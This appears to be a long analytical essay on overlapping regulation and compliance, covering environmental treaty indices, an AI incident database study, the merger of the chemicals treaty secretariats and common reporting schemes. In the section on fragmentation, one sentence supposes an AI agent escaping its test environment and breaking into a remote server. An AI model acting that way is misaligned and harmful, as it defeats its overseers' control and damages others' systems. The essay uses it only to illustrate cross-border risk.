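Ward gives two reasons why central countries might do better. Other members can put more pressure on a country that has many ties to them, since it has more relationships to lose. A well-connected country is also more likely to learn that a policy under one regime is causing harm in an area that another regime covers.

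Self-selection is a serious problem for this explanation. A government whose voters care about the environment is likely to join more environmental regimes and to pollute less, even if the regimes have no effect. Wealth could also explain both the memberships and the lower pollution. Ward found that countries with a more central position in the wider international system had better scores, which fits his view that international ties help, but these countries may score better because they are richer or better governed. His indicators measure sustainability, so they are closer to measures of effectiveness than of compliance.

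*Global-Domestic Linkages in Environmental Politics*, a University of Washington dissertation, found that regional sea conventions made European countries more likely to set up marine protected areas, though less so where fishing interests were strong. This narrower comparison is closer to a test of whether an international agreement leads to domestic action. It also suggests that the economic value of fishing can matter more than the number of agreements.

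The Environmental Conventions Index shows more directly how the same country performs under several treaties. *Implementation of Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Escobar-Pemberthy and Ivanova, 2020) presents results for four: the Ramsar Convention on wetlands, CITES on trade in endangered species, the Basel Convention on hazardous waste and the Stockholm Convention on long-lasting pollutants.

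The Index draws entirely on the reports governments send to the conventions. Researchers sort the questions in each report into five groups: information, management, regulation, technical measures and finance. They score each answer from 1 (the country hasn't carried out the measure) to 5 (it has done so fully). Unanswered questions get 0, and researchers leave out questions that don't apply to the country. They then average the scores within each group and weight the five group averages equally in the overall score.

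Three patterns are possible in such data, and each would mean something different for crowding out:

- If countries that score well on one convention score badly on another, they may be moving staff between them.
- If scores rise and fall together, a common cause such as money or administrative skill probably matters more than competition between treaties.
- If scores are unrelated, performance probably depends on the subject of each treaty.

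The published results come closest to a mixture of the last two. No country does consistently well across all the conventions. Developed countries score much higher on the two pollution treaties, but level of development makes almost no difference on the wetlands and wildlife treaties. Escobar-Pemberthy and Ivanova attribute the pollution gap to the technology and technical capacity needed to manage hazardous waste and pollutants. The Global Environmental Governance Project's *What is the ECI?* argues that the data often disprove the belief that larger, developed nations implement more. The conservation scores support that claim better than the pollution scores do.

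Neither result rules out crowding out, because differences between countries can hide it. Suppose a rich country has ten officials and assigns six to waste and four to wildlife, while a poor country has four and assigns three to waste and one to wildlife. The rich country will probably score higher on both treaties, so the scores will seem to rise together. Yet within each country, moving an official from waste to wildlife leaves one fewer person working on waste.

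Missing reports are another problem, because a country that submits nothing has no score, so the most overloaded governments may drop out of the data. On average, 88% of countries submitted their Ramsar reports, compared with 38% for CITES. Both forms have about 120 questions, so length doesn't explain the difference, but priorities might. CITES also has a separate annual trade report, and countries that fail to submit it for three years face trade sanctions. Officials with limited time may write that report first and neglect the one that the Index uses.

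The Index also partly measures how thoroughly governments report, because of its scoring rules. A government that leaves a question blank scores lower than one that admits it has done nothing. A diligent reporting office could therefore raise a country's scores on several treaties without any change in how the country handles waste or wildlife.

A better test would follow each country over time. The Stockholm Convention took effect in 2004, and the secretariats have put reports online from 2001 onwards. A researcher could check whether countries' Basel scores fell after they took on Stockholm's duties, compared with countries that joined later. Many of the same officials deal with both treaties, so if new treaties crowd out old ones, the effect should be visible in this comparison.

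### AI incidents that breach several frameworks

The nearest thing to such data for AI comes from news reports of failures. In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) started with 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. After removing deliberate misuse, scams, copyright disputes and similar cases, they kept the 480 records from 2020 to 2026 that were relevant to governing AI systems already in use.

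They compared each incident with provisions of three instruments: the EU AI Act, the EU's data protection law (the GDPR), and the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards agency. They flagged 47 incidents, or 9.8%, as non-compliant under at least two of the three. For each pair of instruments, they also calculated the overlap:

overlap = incidents flagged under both ÷ incidents flagged under either

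The overlap ranged from 2.2% to 11.3%. Mumtaz and colleagues conclude that having several regulations "does not function as a safety net by default". They argue that the low overlap means each framework captures partly different failures, and that the incidents that breach more than one framework show that several sets of rules can fail together.

The coding doesn't support the first half of this reading. Software searched the incident reports for keywords, treating words such as "recall" or "shutdown" as signs that a company had withdrawn a system. If a report contained no sign of the monitoring that the AI Act requires, the incident counted as non-compliant. This was the case for 77.1% of the 480 incidents, or about 370. Under the GDPR, incidents with missing information were mostly labelled "insufficient evidence" instead, and only about nine of the 219 incidents it covered counted as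 non-compliant.

The researchers flagged 370 incidents as failures under the AI Act and nine under the GDPR, so the overlap can't exceed 9 ÷ 370, or 2.4%. Since the lowest overlap for any pair was 2.2%, at least eight of the nine GDPR failures must also have been failures under the AI Act. The overlap is low because the researchers treated silence differently under each law.

Many of the alleged failures also weren't breaches of law. The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, so a company could not have violated it in 2021, and NIST's framework is voluntary. Mumtaz and colleagues say they don't mean to replace a legal judgment, and list a comparison with expert coding as future work. Until someone makes that comparison, "non-compliant" in this study means roughly that news reports didn't mention compliance.

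Their most striking result has a related flaw. The researchers rated companies as fully or partly compliant with the AI Act's monitoring duty in 87.5% of cases where the company's own monitoring had detected the incident, against 5.3% where outsiders had found it. But they used the method of detection to decide the rating, so part of the gap follows from the definition. The internally detected group also had only 24 incidents.

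A database of failures cannot show how often overlapping laws prevent harm, because if a second law leads a company to fix a problem before it harms anyone, there is no incident to record. Measuring that benefit would require comparing incident rates for similar AI systems under one law and under several. The study does give some support to the value of having different kinds of overseers, since journalists, users, researchers, regulators and courts brought 95% of the incidents to light. That share is probably too high, because companies seldom publicise the problems they find and fix themselves.

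### The strictest rule and copied laws

Overlap can raise standards even if no second regulator notices anything. When several rules cover the same activity, a company may follow the strictest one everywhere because a single procedure is simpler. Lawyers in an article on Mondaq, a legal news site, expect many multinational businesses to use the EU's AI Act as a global baseline. One is concerned that these businesses would lose the benefit of lighter rules elsewhere. These views are professional opinion rather than data on what companies do.

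A company will follow the strictest rule everywhere if running separate procedures costs more than exceeding the weaker rules. This is likely for work on the model itself. When a developer sells the same model everywhere, a stricter test for dangerous biological knowledge before the European release also benefits customers in New York.

Reports and disclosures are easier to keep separate. A developer can give the EU's AI Office its full safety framework and still publish a redacted version in California. Different instruments can also be strictest on different points. The EU defines a serious incident more broadly, for example, while Illinois requires the audit. A company that wants a single procedure has to combine the strictest requirements of each.

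Using a single procedure for several regimes leaves staff with less to do, and they can do it better, but it also means that one mistake can violate more than one regime. If OpenAI neglects a step in its Frontier Governance Framework, for example, it may breach its duties in both Europe and California.

Legislators can produce a similar effect by copying, as New York did when it amended its RAISE Act to bring it closer to California's SB 53. Environmental negotiators have long borrowed too. For instance, the Montreal Protocol's procedure for dealing with countries that break it was a model for the Kyoto Protocol's. Böhmelt and Spilker (2016), in *The interaction of international institutions from a social network perspective*, studied pairs of environmental agreements from 1952 to 2000 and found that interaction between agreements strongly influenced how similar they were in legalization,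 roughly how binding and precise they are. Their result concerns design, so it doesn't show that states comply better with agreements that resemble each other.

Copying should nonetheless help compliance because it lets companies reuse more of their work and gives several authorities the power to enforce nearly the same duty. If California's attorney general is busy or reluctant to sue, New York's can act under its own law where that law covers the conduct.

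A first law can also make a second easier to pass. Oberthür and Gehring describe how a smaller group of countries can pilot a rule for a larger one. For example, the EU's network of protected nature sites led to a similar network across Europe. EU countries had already accepted the duty to protect such sites, so they had little reason to oppose it in the larger group. Illinois could likewise start from provisions that developers were already following in California and add an audit requirement.

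However, copied laws share their omissions, such as the Medicare breach, which none of the three states' definitions covers. Their regulators therefore miss the same kinds of incident, as in the earlier calculation. A state that copies most of a law but widens its definition of an incident would keep much of the saving in work and catch some of what the others miss.

### Whether to accept fragmentation

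Some writers argue against trying to make AI rules uniform. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* argues that the EU, China, American states and dozens of other countries are building incompatible rules, and that summits may take a long time to produce global governance. It also argues that the important decisions concern particular uses, such as credit scoring, diagnostics and city budgets, and that one set of rules can't suit them all.

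The argument is strongest for those uses, because a bank regulator knows more about credit than an AI office does, and a hospital needs different safeguards from a lender. The argument is weaker for the risks that safety frameworks address, because developers sell the same model in many countries and an agent that escapes its test environment can break into a server on another continent. A global agreement is unlikely, but that doesn't mean several incompatible sets of rules work well.

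The main objection comes from Mumtaz and colleagues, who want governments to put enforcement ahead of new frameworks because rules can multiply without changing what companies do. They also favour unified incident reporting across jurisdictions. Their data are too weak to show that either measure would work, but the redundancy calculation supports putting enforcement first. Raising one regulator's chance of noticing a breach from 30% to 60% improves detection nearly as much as adding two independent regulators at 30% each, and the company answers to only one authority.

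## Merging the secretariats of the chemicals treaties

If overlapping instruments weaken compliance by using up staff time, cutting duplicated work should improve it. Governments have tried this with the Basel, Rotterdam and Stockholm conventions, three treaties on dangerous chemicals and waste. Between 2008 and 2013 they gave them a single secretariat in Geneva and began to hold the treaties' main meetings together. This approach, called clustering, is the mildest kind of consolidation because it changes only the management, and each treaty keeps its own parties and obligations.

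### What the three treaties regulate

The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *2017 Meetings of the Conferences of the Parties* (2017), from a news service that covers UN environmental talks, gives a short history of each treaty. The Basel Convention (1989) controls shipments of hazardous waste across borders. Parties are also meant to produce less of this waste and to treat it close to where it arises. The Rotterdam Convention (1998) covers trade in certain hazardous chemicals and pesticides. It lets each country decide in advance whether to accept imports of a listed chemical, but doesn't ban the chemicals itself. The Stockholm Convention (2001) goes further, requiring parties to stop or restrict making and using persistent organic pollutants, which break down slowly and build up in people and animals. It initially covered twelve of these, including the pesticide DDT.

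One chemical can fall under all three treaties. An example is PFOS, which was a common ingredient of firefighting foam. Stockholm's parties restricted it in 2009, and Rotterdam's parties added it to their list in 2013. A country that ships its old foam abroad for destruction will usually have to follow Basel's rules on waste as well.

The treaties' main duties cover separate tasks: restricting chemicals, deciding on imports and shipping waste. Most of the duplication was in administration. For each treaty, governments had to provide national contacts, information and delegates for meetings, and each secretariat had its own managers and procedures. Merging the secretariats could remove some of this duplication without changing any treaty.

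### How governments merged the management

In 2005 the secretariats of the Rotterdam and Stockholm conventions joined Basel's in Geneva. Switzerland, the host country, then called for closer integration, arguing that the growing number of rules and institutions risked duplication and contradictions, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), a think tank. This was the same worry about treaty congestion, but as a major donor Switzerland would also save money.

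No single body had authority over all three treaties, so the parties to each had to agree separately at every step. In 2006 they set up a joint working group of 45 party representatives, 15 for each treaty. IISD reported that the group agreed on all its recommendations at its third and last meeting, in Rome in March 2008. Basel's parties adopted matching decisions in June 2008, Rotterdam's in October 2008 and Stockholm's in May 2009.

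In February 2010 the three conferences of the parties met at the same time in Bali. They approved joint legal, financial and computer services, matching budget cycles and a single executive head. Jim Willis, a former official of the US Environmental Protection Agency, took that post in April 2011. In February 2012 he merged the secretariats into one organisation with branches for administration, convention operations, technical assistance and scientific support. The part of Rotterdam's secretariat that the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) runs in Rome stayed separate. The conferences first held their ordinary meetings back to back in Geneva in April and May 2013.

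In *Lessons Learned from the BRS Conventions Synergies Process*, a paper for the non-profit Stakeholder Forum, Boljkovac, Schally and Dodds (2026) describe the conditions that made the merger acceptable. (BRS stands for the three treaties, and "synergies" was the official name for the reform.) The treaties stayed legally separate, so each conference still adopts its own decisions, even when all three decisions have identical wording. The reorganisation had to be cost-neutral, and any savings were meant to help parties implement the treaties, particularly in developing countries.

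These conditions addressed objections from some of Basel's parties, who feared that their treaty, the oldest of the three, would lose importance, and from some developing countries, which feared that they would receive less money. The conditions also limited what the merger could achieve, because a country that was a party to all three treaties in 2013 kept all its existing duties.

### The 2013 review

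The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and the FAO had their evaluation offices review the reform, and the result was *Review of the arrangements adopted pursuant to the “Synergies Decisions”* (Risby and Amador, 2013). The two consultants collected their evidence between March and August 2012, only months after the merger.

The review lists 73 interviewees, 37 of whom worked for the secretariats under review. The reviewers also chose 14 governments to interview, but seven gave no meaningful reply. They visited Brazil, the Czech Republic and Uruguay, but couldn't make planned visits to Kenya and South Africa because the officials they needed weren't available.

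The survey provided even less evidence. It stayed open for four months, and 17 of 179 parties answered, 11 of them developing countries or former communist economies in transition. Several governments said they were too busy preparing for a UN summit and for negotiations on a new mercury treaty. Officials' workload was therefore one reason it was hard to evaluate a reform meant to reduce it. This is a small piece of evidence for treaty congestion, although answering the survey was voluntary, not a treaty obligation.

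Risby and Amador found the clearest progress in the secretariat itself. It now had a single structure, most staff supported the change, and one person could attend a workshop that might previously have needed three. Staff were also writing 77 standard procedures to make their work consistent. But the reorganisation took up staff time. Many interviewees said it had delayed the joint work planned for 2012, though the secretariat officially attributed the delay to a lack of funding. Uncertainty about jobs hurt morale, and some people left.

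#### The estimated savings

The secretariat estimated that the reform would save between $2,281,532 and $2,552,498 in 2012–2013, but it didn't provide a baseline, so Risby and Amador couldn't check the figures. Mexico had asked for a comparison of the old and new structures' costs.

The secretariat expected more than half of the estimated savings, between $1,196,910 and $1,467,976, to come from holding the 2013 conferences together in Geneva. These conferences hadn't taken place when the review came out. The other savings, including two discontinued senior posts, a floor of office space, less travel and fewer printers, came to about $1.1 million. Critics pointed out that the new structure also needed four senior branch chiefs, and that the FAO would have provided meeting rooms in Rome for free.

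Even if the full amount was real and all of it went to implementation, it would have been small. Divided equally among 179 parties, it comes to $6,400 to $7,100 each a year. That could pay for a training course or a few weeks of a consultant's time, but not for a laboratory or an inspection service. Dividing it among only the poorest 50 parties would give each about $23,000 to $26,000 a year, which might pay for a junior official in some countries. The reallocation therefore mattered less than whether the merger reduced governments' work.

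#### The work inside ministries

Some governments were coordinating their own work before the decisions of 2008–2009. Uruguay created an advisory commission on the environment in the early 1990s and a working group on chemicals in 2007. Brazil set up a national commission on chemical safety in the early 2000s, which brought ministries, companies and civil society together about four times a year. The reform can't have caused these efforts, and Risby and Amador found no evidence that it had caused the coordination they saw in other countries.

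Coordination also did not always simplify the work. In Uruguay, four ministries still acted as national authorities for the Rotterdam Convention alone, and the environment ministry largely controlled the working group's agenda. In Brazil, by contrast, the foreign ministry was the contact for all three treaties.

According to the secretariat's records, 72 of the countries that belonged to all three treaties in June 2012 used the same contact for at least two of them, and 56 used different contacts for each. This difference affects how much a merged secretariat can help. An official who handles all three treaties can deal with one office in Geneva and reuse some of what she learns. Three officials in three ministries may each receive better-organised correspondence, but they still have three separate jobs to do. The figures are from a single date, so they can't establish whether the merger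 led any country to combine its contacts.

Risby and Amador concluded that national coordination had "yet to lead to observable improvements" in implementation. They found little progress on harmonising national laws and no substantive evidence of better protection for health or the environment. Governments blamed shortages of staff and expertise, rivalry between ministries, weak enforcement and a lack of data, none of which results from having three secretariats in Geneva.

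One project suggests what a joint team could do. In 2006 the cargo ship *Probo Koala* unloaded toxic waste at Abidjan in Ivory Coast, and a local contractor dumped it around the city. More than 30,000 people were reportedly injured. Legal and technical experts from the three secretariats later supported a single review of the country's laws, which also covered international health rules and a treaty on pollution from ships. The government used the review to write new regulations. Having one review probably saved Ivorian officials some work, though a disaster of this size would have drawn money and attention however the secretariats were organized.

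The reform had also not yet reduced governments' reporting requirements. Basel still required a report every year and Stockholm one every four years. Simplifying the reports was a priority for national officials, but the work was behind schedule. Six of the 11 developing or transition countries in the survey saw their administrative burden fall, three of them only slightly, but 11 countries are too few to generalise from.

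The review therefore provides weak evidence against treaty congestion. If duplicated work at home causes poor compliance, we shouldn't expect a reform that leaves most of that work in place to fix it. Risby and Amador also called their review premature and recommended another in 2016. They didn't measure compliance, because the terms of reference the parties had approved excluded it.

A joint office for AI incident reports would have the same limit. If California, New York and Illinois shared one office but each kept its own form and deadline, the states could save on rent and technical staff, but a developer would still have to write three reports. The comparison with the chemicals treaties is closest for reporting and weaker for model testing, because no secretariat ever carried out inspections for the parties.

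### The second review

In 2013 the parties ordered an independent review of the reform's effects at all levels, due by their 2017 meetings, according to the BRS Secretariat's *2013 Review of arrangements*. The consultancy Moore Stephens carried it out. The consultants interviewed 100 people, received about 150 survey responses and made 40 recommendations, according to the Secretariat's *2017 Review of arrangements*. This was a broader base than in 2012, but the responses came from secretariat staff, regional centres and partner organisations as well as governments. The steering committee included the executives of the organisation under review.

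By then the merged secretariat had been working for four years, so it was harder to explain limited results by saying it was too early. Boljkovac and colleagues say the review found clear organisational and operational benefits, but that the gains were mostly incremental and managerial. This was similar to the 2013 verdict, even though the secretariat had since been through a second budget cycle, which Risby and Amador had hoped would make wider results visible.

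Governments' reactions were polite but mixed. The EU said that the reform had improved how the treaties operated, while China wanted more attention to efficiency and effectiveness. The parties welcomed the review and invited suggestions for further steps by June 2018. IISD's Earth Negotiations Bulletin described the institutionalisation of the reform as "clearer than ever before", but at the same meetings the EU worried that implementation was "slowing". A reform can become permanent because it makes administrators' work easier, even if it doesn't improve compliance.

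### Information that parties send

A longer test could use Indicator 12.4.1 of the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, a set of targets that governments adopted in 2015. The indicator measures how much of the required information parties send under five treaties. Three of these share the merged secretariat, while the Montreal Protocol on ozone and the Minamata Convention on mercury each have their own. At first sight, this allows a good comparison of treaties with and without the merger.

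UNEP's *SDG indicator metadata* (2024) explains the scoring. For each treaty, a country earns points for what it sends over five years, and its score is the percentage of the maximum:

score = points earned ÷ points available × 100

Under Basel, a country earns one point for naming national contacts and one for each annual report, for a maximum of six. Under Montreal, it earns 15 points for each annual report and five for information about its licensing system, for a maximum of 80. Under Minamata, it earns five points for naming a contact and 15 for a report.

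The same behaviour can therefore produce different scores under different treaties. A country that names its contacts and sends nothing else gets 17% under Basel, 25% under Minamata if one report is due, and 0% under Montreal. UNEP's definition of the Stockholm score includes national reports, but its list of points has none for them. Countries also get a point for each amendment that doesn't bind them, so a country's score could rise without it sending anything new.

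Timing is a bigger problem, because the baseline period, 2010–2014, includes about two years before the February 2012 merger and three years after it. The later periods, 2015–2019 and 2020–2024, are entirely after the merger. Minamata took effect only in August 2017, so it has no earlier record. A rise in the three merged treaties' scores after 2014 could be a delayed benefit of the merger, but a flat score wouldn't rule out a jump in 2012.

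The treaties also differ in ways that affect reporting more directly than a shared office does:

| Treaty | Secretariat | Financial mechanism for poorer parties | Compliance committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basel | Merged in 2012 | None comparable to Stockholm's | 17th meeting in June 2026 |
| Rotterdam | Merged in 2012, except the FAO's part | None comparable to Stockholm's | Fourth meeting in June 2026 |
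| Stockholm | Merged in 2012 | Global Environment Facility | Second meeting in June 2026 |
| Montreal | Separate | Its own Multilateral Fund | Implementation Committee |
| Minamata | Separate | Global Environment Facility and a programme of its own | Implementation and Compliance Committee |

The Montreal Protocol is the hardest treaty to use as a comparison. Since 1991 its Multilateral Fund has paid developing countries' agreed costs of giving up ozone-destroying chemicals. It also helps pay for national ozone offices, whose staff collect the data and write the reports. An environment ministry may therefore have paid staff who send its Montreal report on time even when its Basel report is late.

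Montreal's parties also face consequences if they don't report. An Implementation Committee examines missing data and recommends a response. The parties then decide as a group, and can offer help, issue a warning or suspend a country's rights under the treaty. Losing access to the fund would be a serious penalty for a government that relies on it to pay staff. Parties mostly report quantities of listed substances, along with emissions of HFC-23, the waste gas behind the earlier conflict with the climate treaty.

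If Montreal scores higher than the merged treaties, the reason could be its fund, its committee or its narrower subject, so a higher score would not mean that separate secretariats work better. It would still show that a treaty can get good reports without sharing its management, which matters to anyone who expects a merger to solve a reporting problem.

UNEP gives a reporting rate of 89% for the Minamata Convention's first short national reports, which were due at the end of 2019. That is high for a young treaty with a separate secretariat. But the short form has only four questions, far fewer than a full report, so its brevity may have raised the rate more than anything the secretariat did.

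Separate figures for each kind of information would be more useful than a combined score. UNEP's *SDG Indicator 12.4.1* proposes counting annual reports, national plans and other notices separately. Basel would then be the best test, since its parties owed a report every year before and after the merger. A researcher could track the share of reports that arrived from, say, 2006 to 2018 and compare the trend with Montreal's. The fund would still raise Montreal's level, but because the fund existed throughout, it would distort the change in 2012 much less. The same data could also show whether the 72 countries with shared contacts gained more than the 56 without them, as they should have if the merger saved officials' time.

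### The Stockholm Convention after the merger

The Stockholm Convention has the most detailed later record because it requires regular evaluations of its effectiveness. A committee finished the first evaluation in October 2016, for the parties' 2017 meeting. According to the convention's website, the committee found that the treaty provided an effective framework but that "inadequate implementation is the key issue". National reports and plans contained too little data for a full assessment.

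The second evaluation, in 2023, eleven years after the merger, noted progress but again listed limited data as a major challenge. This counts against any claim that joint management had solved the problem. Reporting may still have improved, because the evaluators may have needed more from each report as the parties added chemicals to the treaty.

The monitoring results were better. Concentrations of the original pollutants in air and in people had fallen or stayed low, and those of newer ones were beginning to fall in most cases. But according to the Stockholm Convention website, some of the restrictions responsible predated the treaty, and so also the merger. The results are evidence that banning these chemicals works, but they provide little evidence about the effect of a shared secretariat.

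Until recently, Stockholm also had no procedure for dealing with parties that failed to comply. Its parties couldn't agree on one in 2013 or 2017, and the 2023 evaluation still listed it as missing. Rotterdam's parties also failed to agree on one in 2017. Both treaties had the same managers as Basel, which already had a compliance committee, so a working model was available. But governments hadn't agreed on whether to accept this kind of scrutiny, and shared management can't produce that agreement.

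Stockholm's committee has since begun work. At its second meeting, in June 2026, it identified compliance questions about 21 parties' naming of national contacts, according to the Stockholm Convention (2026) website. That is about 11% of the parties, and naming a contact is one of the easiest duties in the treaty. On 19 June the compliance committees of all three treaties held their first joint session, more than fourteen years after the secretariats merged.

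A joint session could help the committees notice when the same country is behind on several treaties and offer it help with all of them together. It could also show them whether a government is neglecting one treaty in favor of another, as selective compliance would predict. One session is too little evidence to judge whether either benefit occurs.

The next evidence should come from the Stockholm Convention's sixth national reports, which were due on 31 August 2026 and which the parties will consider in Panama City in April 2027. The convention's *National Reports* page shows that the parties extended the first two deadlines, both from before the merger, by seven and nine months. It lists no extension for the four since. More governments may now report on time, or the parties may only have stopped granting extensions. The number of reports that arrived by each deadline would show which,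 though a new electronic reporting system could explain part of any improvement.

### Whether small delegations benefited

Boljkovac and colleagues give a more positive account of the reform than this record. They argue that joint meetings, shared agendas and harmonised documents made participation much cheaper, particularly for small delegations and developing countries. They also credit the reform with more coherent technical help and a stronger position within the UN.

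The meeting dates support part of this claim. In 2011 the Stockholm conference met in Geneva in April, the Rotterdam conference in Geneva in June, and the Basel conference in Cartagena, Colombia, in October. Each took five working days. In 2017 all three met in Geneva within ten working days. A delegate who attended all three made one trip instead of three and spent five fewer days in meetings.

That is a real saving for an office of two people. But the conferences meet every second year, so saving five days averages two and a half a year. If each avoided trip also saved two days of travel, the total would be four and a half days a year. The annual report to Basel, the import decisions under Rotterdam, the plans under Stockholm, inspections and the drafting of laws all remain.

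Joint meetings can also be harder for one person to follow. In 2017, negotiating groups on the budget, technical assistance and the reform itself met during the same two weeks as the sessions on each treaty. A large delegation can send someone to each, but a single delegate has to choose. Boljkovac and colleagues do not report delegations' costs before and after the merger, or how many sessions small delegations attended.

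Their paper also explains why cheaper meetings might not improve implementation. Under Stockholm, the needs that countries identified in their national plans far exceeded the money available, and many developing countries lacked experts, laboratories, regulations and reporting systems. They add that the reform made funding more predictable without necessarily increasing it, which agrees with the 2013 review. The reform probably made it easier for poorer governments to take part in decisions, but many still lacked the capacity at home to carry those decisions out.

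### The UN80 proposals

The chemicals merger has become a model for a wider reform. In 2025, its 80th anniversary year, the UN launched UN80, an effort to cut costs and duplication. The heads of UNEP and the UN climate secretariat lead its Work Package 27, which covers the environment. According to the UN (2026) progress update of 27 April, they would complete an assessment of current arrangements by June, and the Secretary-General would issue an information brief in September. Governments might then consider proposals.

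IISD (2026) reported on a 16 June briefing in Bonn about the draft, which had ten recommendations. Three concern treaties directly: exploring consolidation where feasible, strengthening joint programmes, and sharing more administration while harmonising reports. Others include a stronger role for the UN Environment Assembly and support centres that use AI to help governments find assistance, starting with one for climate. The final report was due to reach the General Assembly in September 2026. As of the June briefing, the recommendations were still drafts and had not changed any treaty's obligations.

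The draft cites the Basel, Rotterdam and Stockholm reform as proof that treaties can share both administration and programmes. The evidence is stronger for shared administration, which survived two reviews and has lasted more than a decade. The evidence for results from joint programmes consists mostly of individual projects.

The savings may also be harder to repeat. The three chemicals secretariats were already in Geneva, so they could give up a floor of offices. Boljkovac and colleagues suggest next clustering biodiversity treaties whose secretariats are in Montreal, Geneva and Bonn. They consider location secondary because staff can work together online. That may be true of legal advice and computer services, but working online wouldn't save as much on rent, and moving staff would cost money first.

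Of the three recommendations on treaties, harmonised reporting would help national officials most, because it would reduce work that the chemicals merger mostly left in place. It would also be harder to agree on, since the parties to each treaty would have to accept changes to its reporting questions.

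## Common reports for several instruments

A common report is meant to reduce the duplicated work that remained inside ministries after the chemicals merger. Staff collect the facts once and use them for several instruments, so more of their work can be reused. They can do this with a shared core document, a shared portal or a crosswalk, each of which saves different work.

| Device | How it works | Work it saves | Work it leaves |
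|---|---|---|---|
| Shared core document | The actor writes down once the facts that every authority needs, and sends all of them the same text | Writing the same background repeatedly | Questions specific to each instrument, and follow-up from each authority |
| Shared portal | One website stores the actor's information or forwards it to several authorities | Retyping, and finding the right office | Differences between forms, definitions and deadlines |
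| Crosswalk | A table matches the requirements of one instrument to those of another | Working out which existing evidence meets a new requirement | Producing any missing evidence, and submitting it to each authority |

The time a common report saves depends on whether staff already reused their data. Suppose that an official needs 30 days to gather data on her country's wetlands and wildlife, and 5 days to fill in one treaty's form (the numbers are invented). If she gathers the data afresh for each of five treaties, she spends 175 days. If she gathers it once and reuses it, she spends 55. A single form with five short supplements might take 15 days to fill in, for a total of 45. Supporters of the single form could claim that it saves 130 days, but she could save 120 of those just by reusing her data.

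### The Pacific trial of a single form

Pacific island states have some of the smallest environment agencies in the world, so they should gain the most from a common report. In 2007 Australia's environment department (DEWHA) and the Pacific Regional Environment Programme began designing one for five treaties: the Convention on Biological Diversity, CITES, the Ramsar Convention, and the conventions on migratory species and world heritage.

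*Streamlined Reporting for Pacific Island Countries (PICs) to the Biodiversity-Related MEAs* (Jaques, 2008) describes a report in which every country would complete a core section on its laws, strategies and biodiversity, then a supplement for each treaty it belonged to. Samoa, a party to all five treaties, would complete the whole form, while the Cook Islands would complete the core and two supplements. Each country would write one report per reporting period, potentially every three years.

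Eight countries tried the form in 2008 and 2009, and the department also sent it to the five secretariats. DEWHA's *Streamlined reporting by Pacific Island countries to the biodiversity-related multilateral environmental agreements* (2009) summarises their replies. The biodiversity secretariat supported the form and suggested more questions, for example on invasive species and climate change. CITES also liked it but wanted some of its annual requirements added and had difficulty fitting its cycle to three years. The migratory species secretariat praised the design but had launched its own online form in 2008 and couldn't support a competing one. The World Heritage Centre noted that its convention also covers cultural sites and that its reports are due every six years. Ramsar's secretariat hadn't replied.

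By July 2010, according to DEWHA's final report of the same title (2010), no treaty's governing body had endorsed the form for official use. The department had drafted example reports for the eight countries, but the trial produced no official submissions. Participants expected to save staff time and money, but neither of the department's reports measured hours worked or the punctuality or quality of reporting. Australian officials also ran workshops in the countries that joined in 2009, which may have made the form seem easier than it would be for an official working alone.

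The obstacle was that each treaty's parties had to approve, as they would for the UN80 proposal on harmonised reports. Two secretariats had also just spent money on new systems. A later Pacific project avoided the need for approval by working on countries' data, which they can organise without treaty approval. From 2017 to 2023, according to UNEP (2025), the project aimed to build national and regional databases that countries could use for planning and reporting.

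### The DaRT data tool

UNEP's Data Reporting Tool (DaRT) applies the same idea worldwide. It gives each country a private online workspace where ministries store information and reuse it in reports to several biodiversity treaties. UNEP's *Welcome to DART* describes the principle as "enter once, re-use several times". DaRT is a shared portal for officials within a country, and each treaty still has its own reporting form.

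The tool's uptake is hard to measure. After a launch in March 2019, UNEP reported that 13 countries had adopted it, including Belgium, Cameroon, China, Kenya and Switzerland. Around the biodiversity convention's 15th conference, Women4Biodiversity, an advocacy group, put the number of users at 45, citing the tool's website. That website now lists workspaces for nearly every state, along with a practice country called Testland, so a listing doesn't show that anyone uses the workspace. The increase from 13 to 45 may partly come from counting workspaces as users.

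A representative from Cameroon, the first country to put DaRT into operation, credited it with helping to reduce inconsistencies and costs. But UNEP's figures measure adoption, not whether reports became more punctual or accurate. A researcher could compare adopters' submission dates before and after they adopted the tool with those of similar countries that didn't, though self-selection would still be a problem.

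Switzerland is one of the tool's funders. At a September 2025 meeting of InforMEA (2025), the UN's information portal on environmental treaties, the Swiss official Norbert Bärlocher said that a decade of work had still not produced a fully effective "one-stop shop" for reporting. He blamed the treaties' legal independence and the complexity of the UN system.

Bärlocher also estimated that 60% to 70% of reporting data recurs across several reports and conventions. If the same share of the work carried over, then by the earlier formula five reports would take 2.2 to 2.6 times the staff time of one, instead of five times. However, he cited no study, and the share of data that recurs isn't the share of work saved, since copying a population figure takes seconds while a figure that only one treaty requires may take a field survey.

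### Simpler reports on human rights

The Pacific form borrowed its central idea from UN human rights reporting. In 2002 the UN Secretary-General proposed that each state write a single report on all its human rights treaties. Governments, experts and NGOs meeting in Liechtenstein rejected the idea the following year, partly because the concerns of particular groups, such as children or migrant workers, could be overlooked in a single report. The UN settled instead on a common core document, which covers a country's population, political system and general legal protections. The state adds a shorter report for each treaty.

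Nine committees of independent experts, known as treaty bodies, review these reports. Many of them also offer a simplified reporting procedure. Under the standard procedure, a state writes a report, receives a list of questions about it and then writes replies. Under the simplified one, the committee sends its questions first and the replies serve as the report. Based on the UN's word limits and guidance, this cuts the maximum paperwork for a periodic review from about 31,900 words to 21,200. The simplified procedure saves a round of writing under one treaty, but doesn't by itself let a state reuse an answer for another treaty.

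In April 2014 the General Assembly adopted resolution 68/268, which encouraged these methods, set word limits, gave the committees more meeting time and started a training programme for officials. The United Nations' *Status of the human rights treaty body system* (2016) reports the early results.

The backlog consists of reports that states have submitted but no committee has reviewed. At the end of 2015, three committees had 153 of these reports, 60% of the total, so the whole backlog was about 255. It had fallen by 15% since 2013, which implies a backlog of about 300 that year. Geneva Academy's *Treaty Bodies, States and NGOs Discuss the Last Report* (2020) gives a backlog of 183, citing a later report by the Secretary-General.

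Overdue reports, which states have not submitted, are a separate problem. In January 2016, only 25 of 197 states (13%) had submitted everything they owed, and 56% of the reports due to the committee on racial discrimination were missing. According to the 2020 account, the share of fully compliant states had risen slightly but was still below 20%, and 569 reports were overdue.

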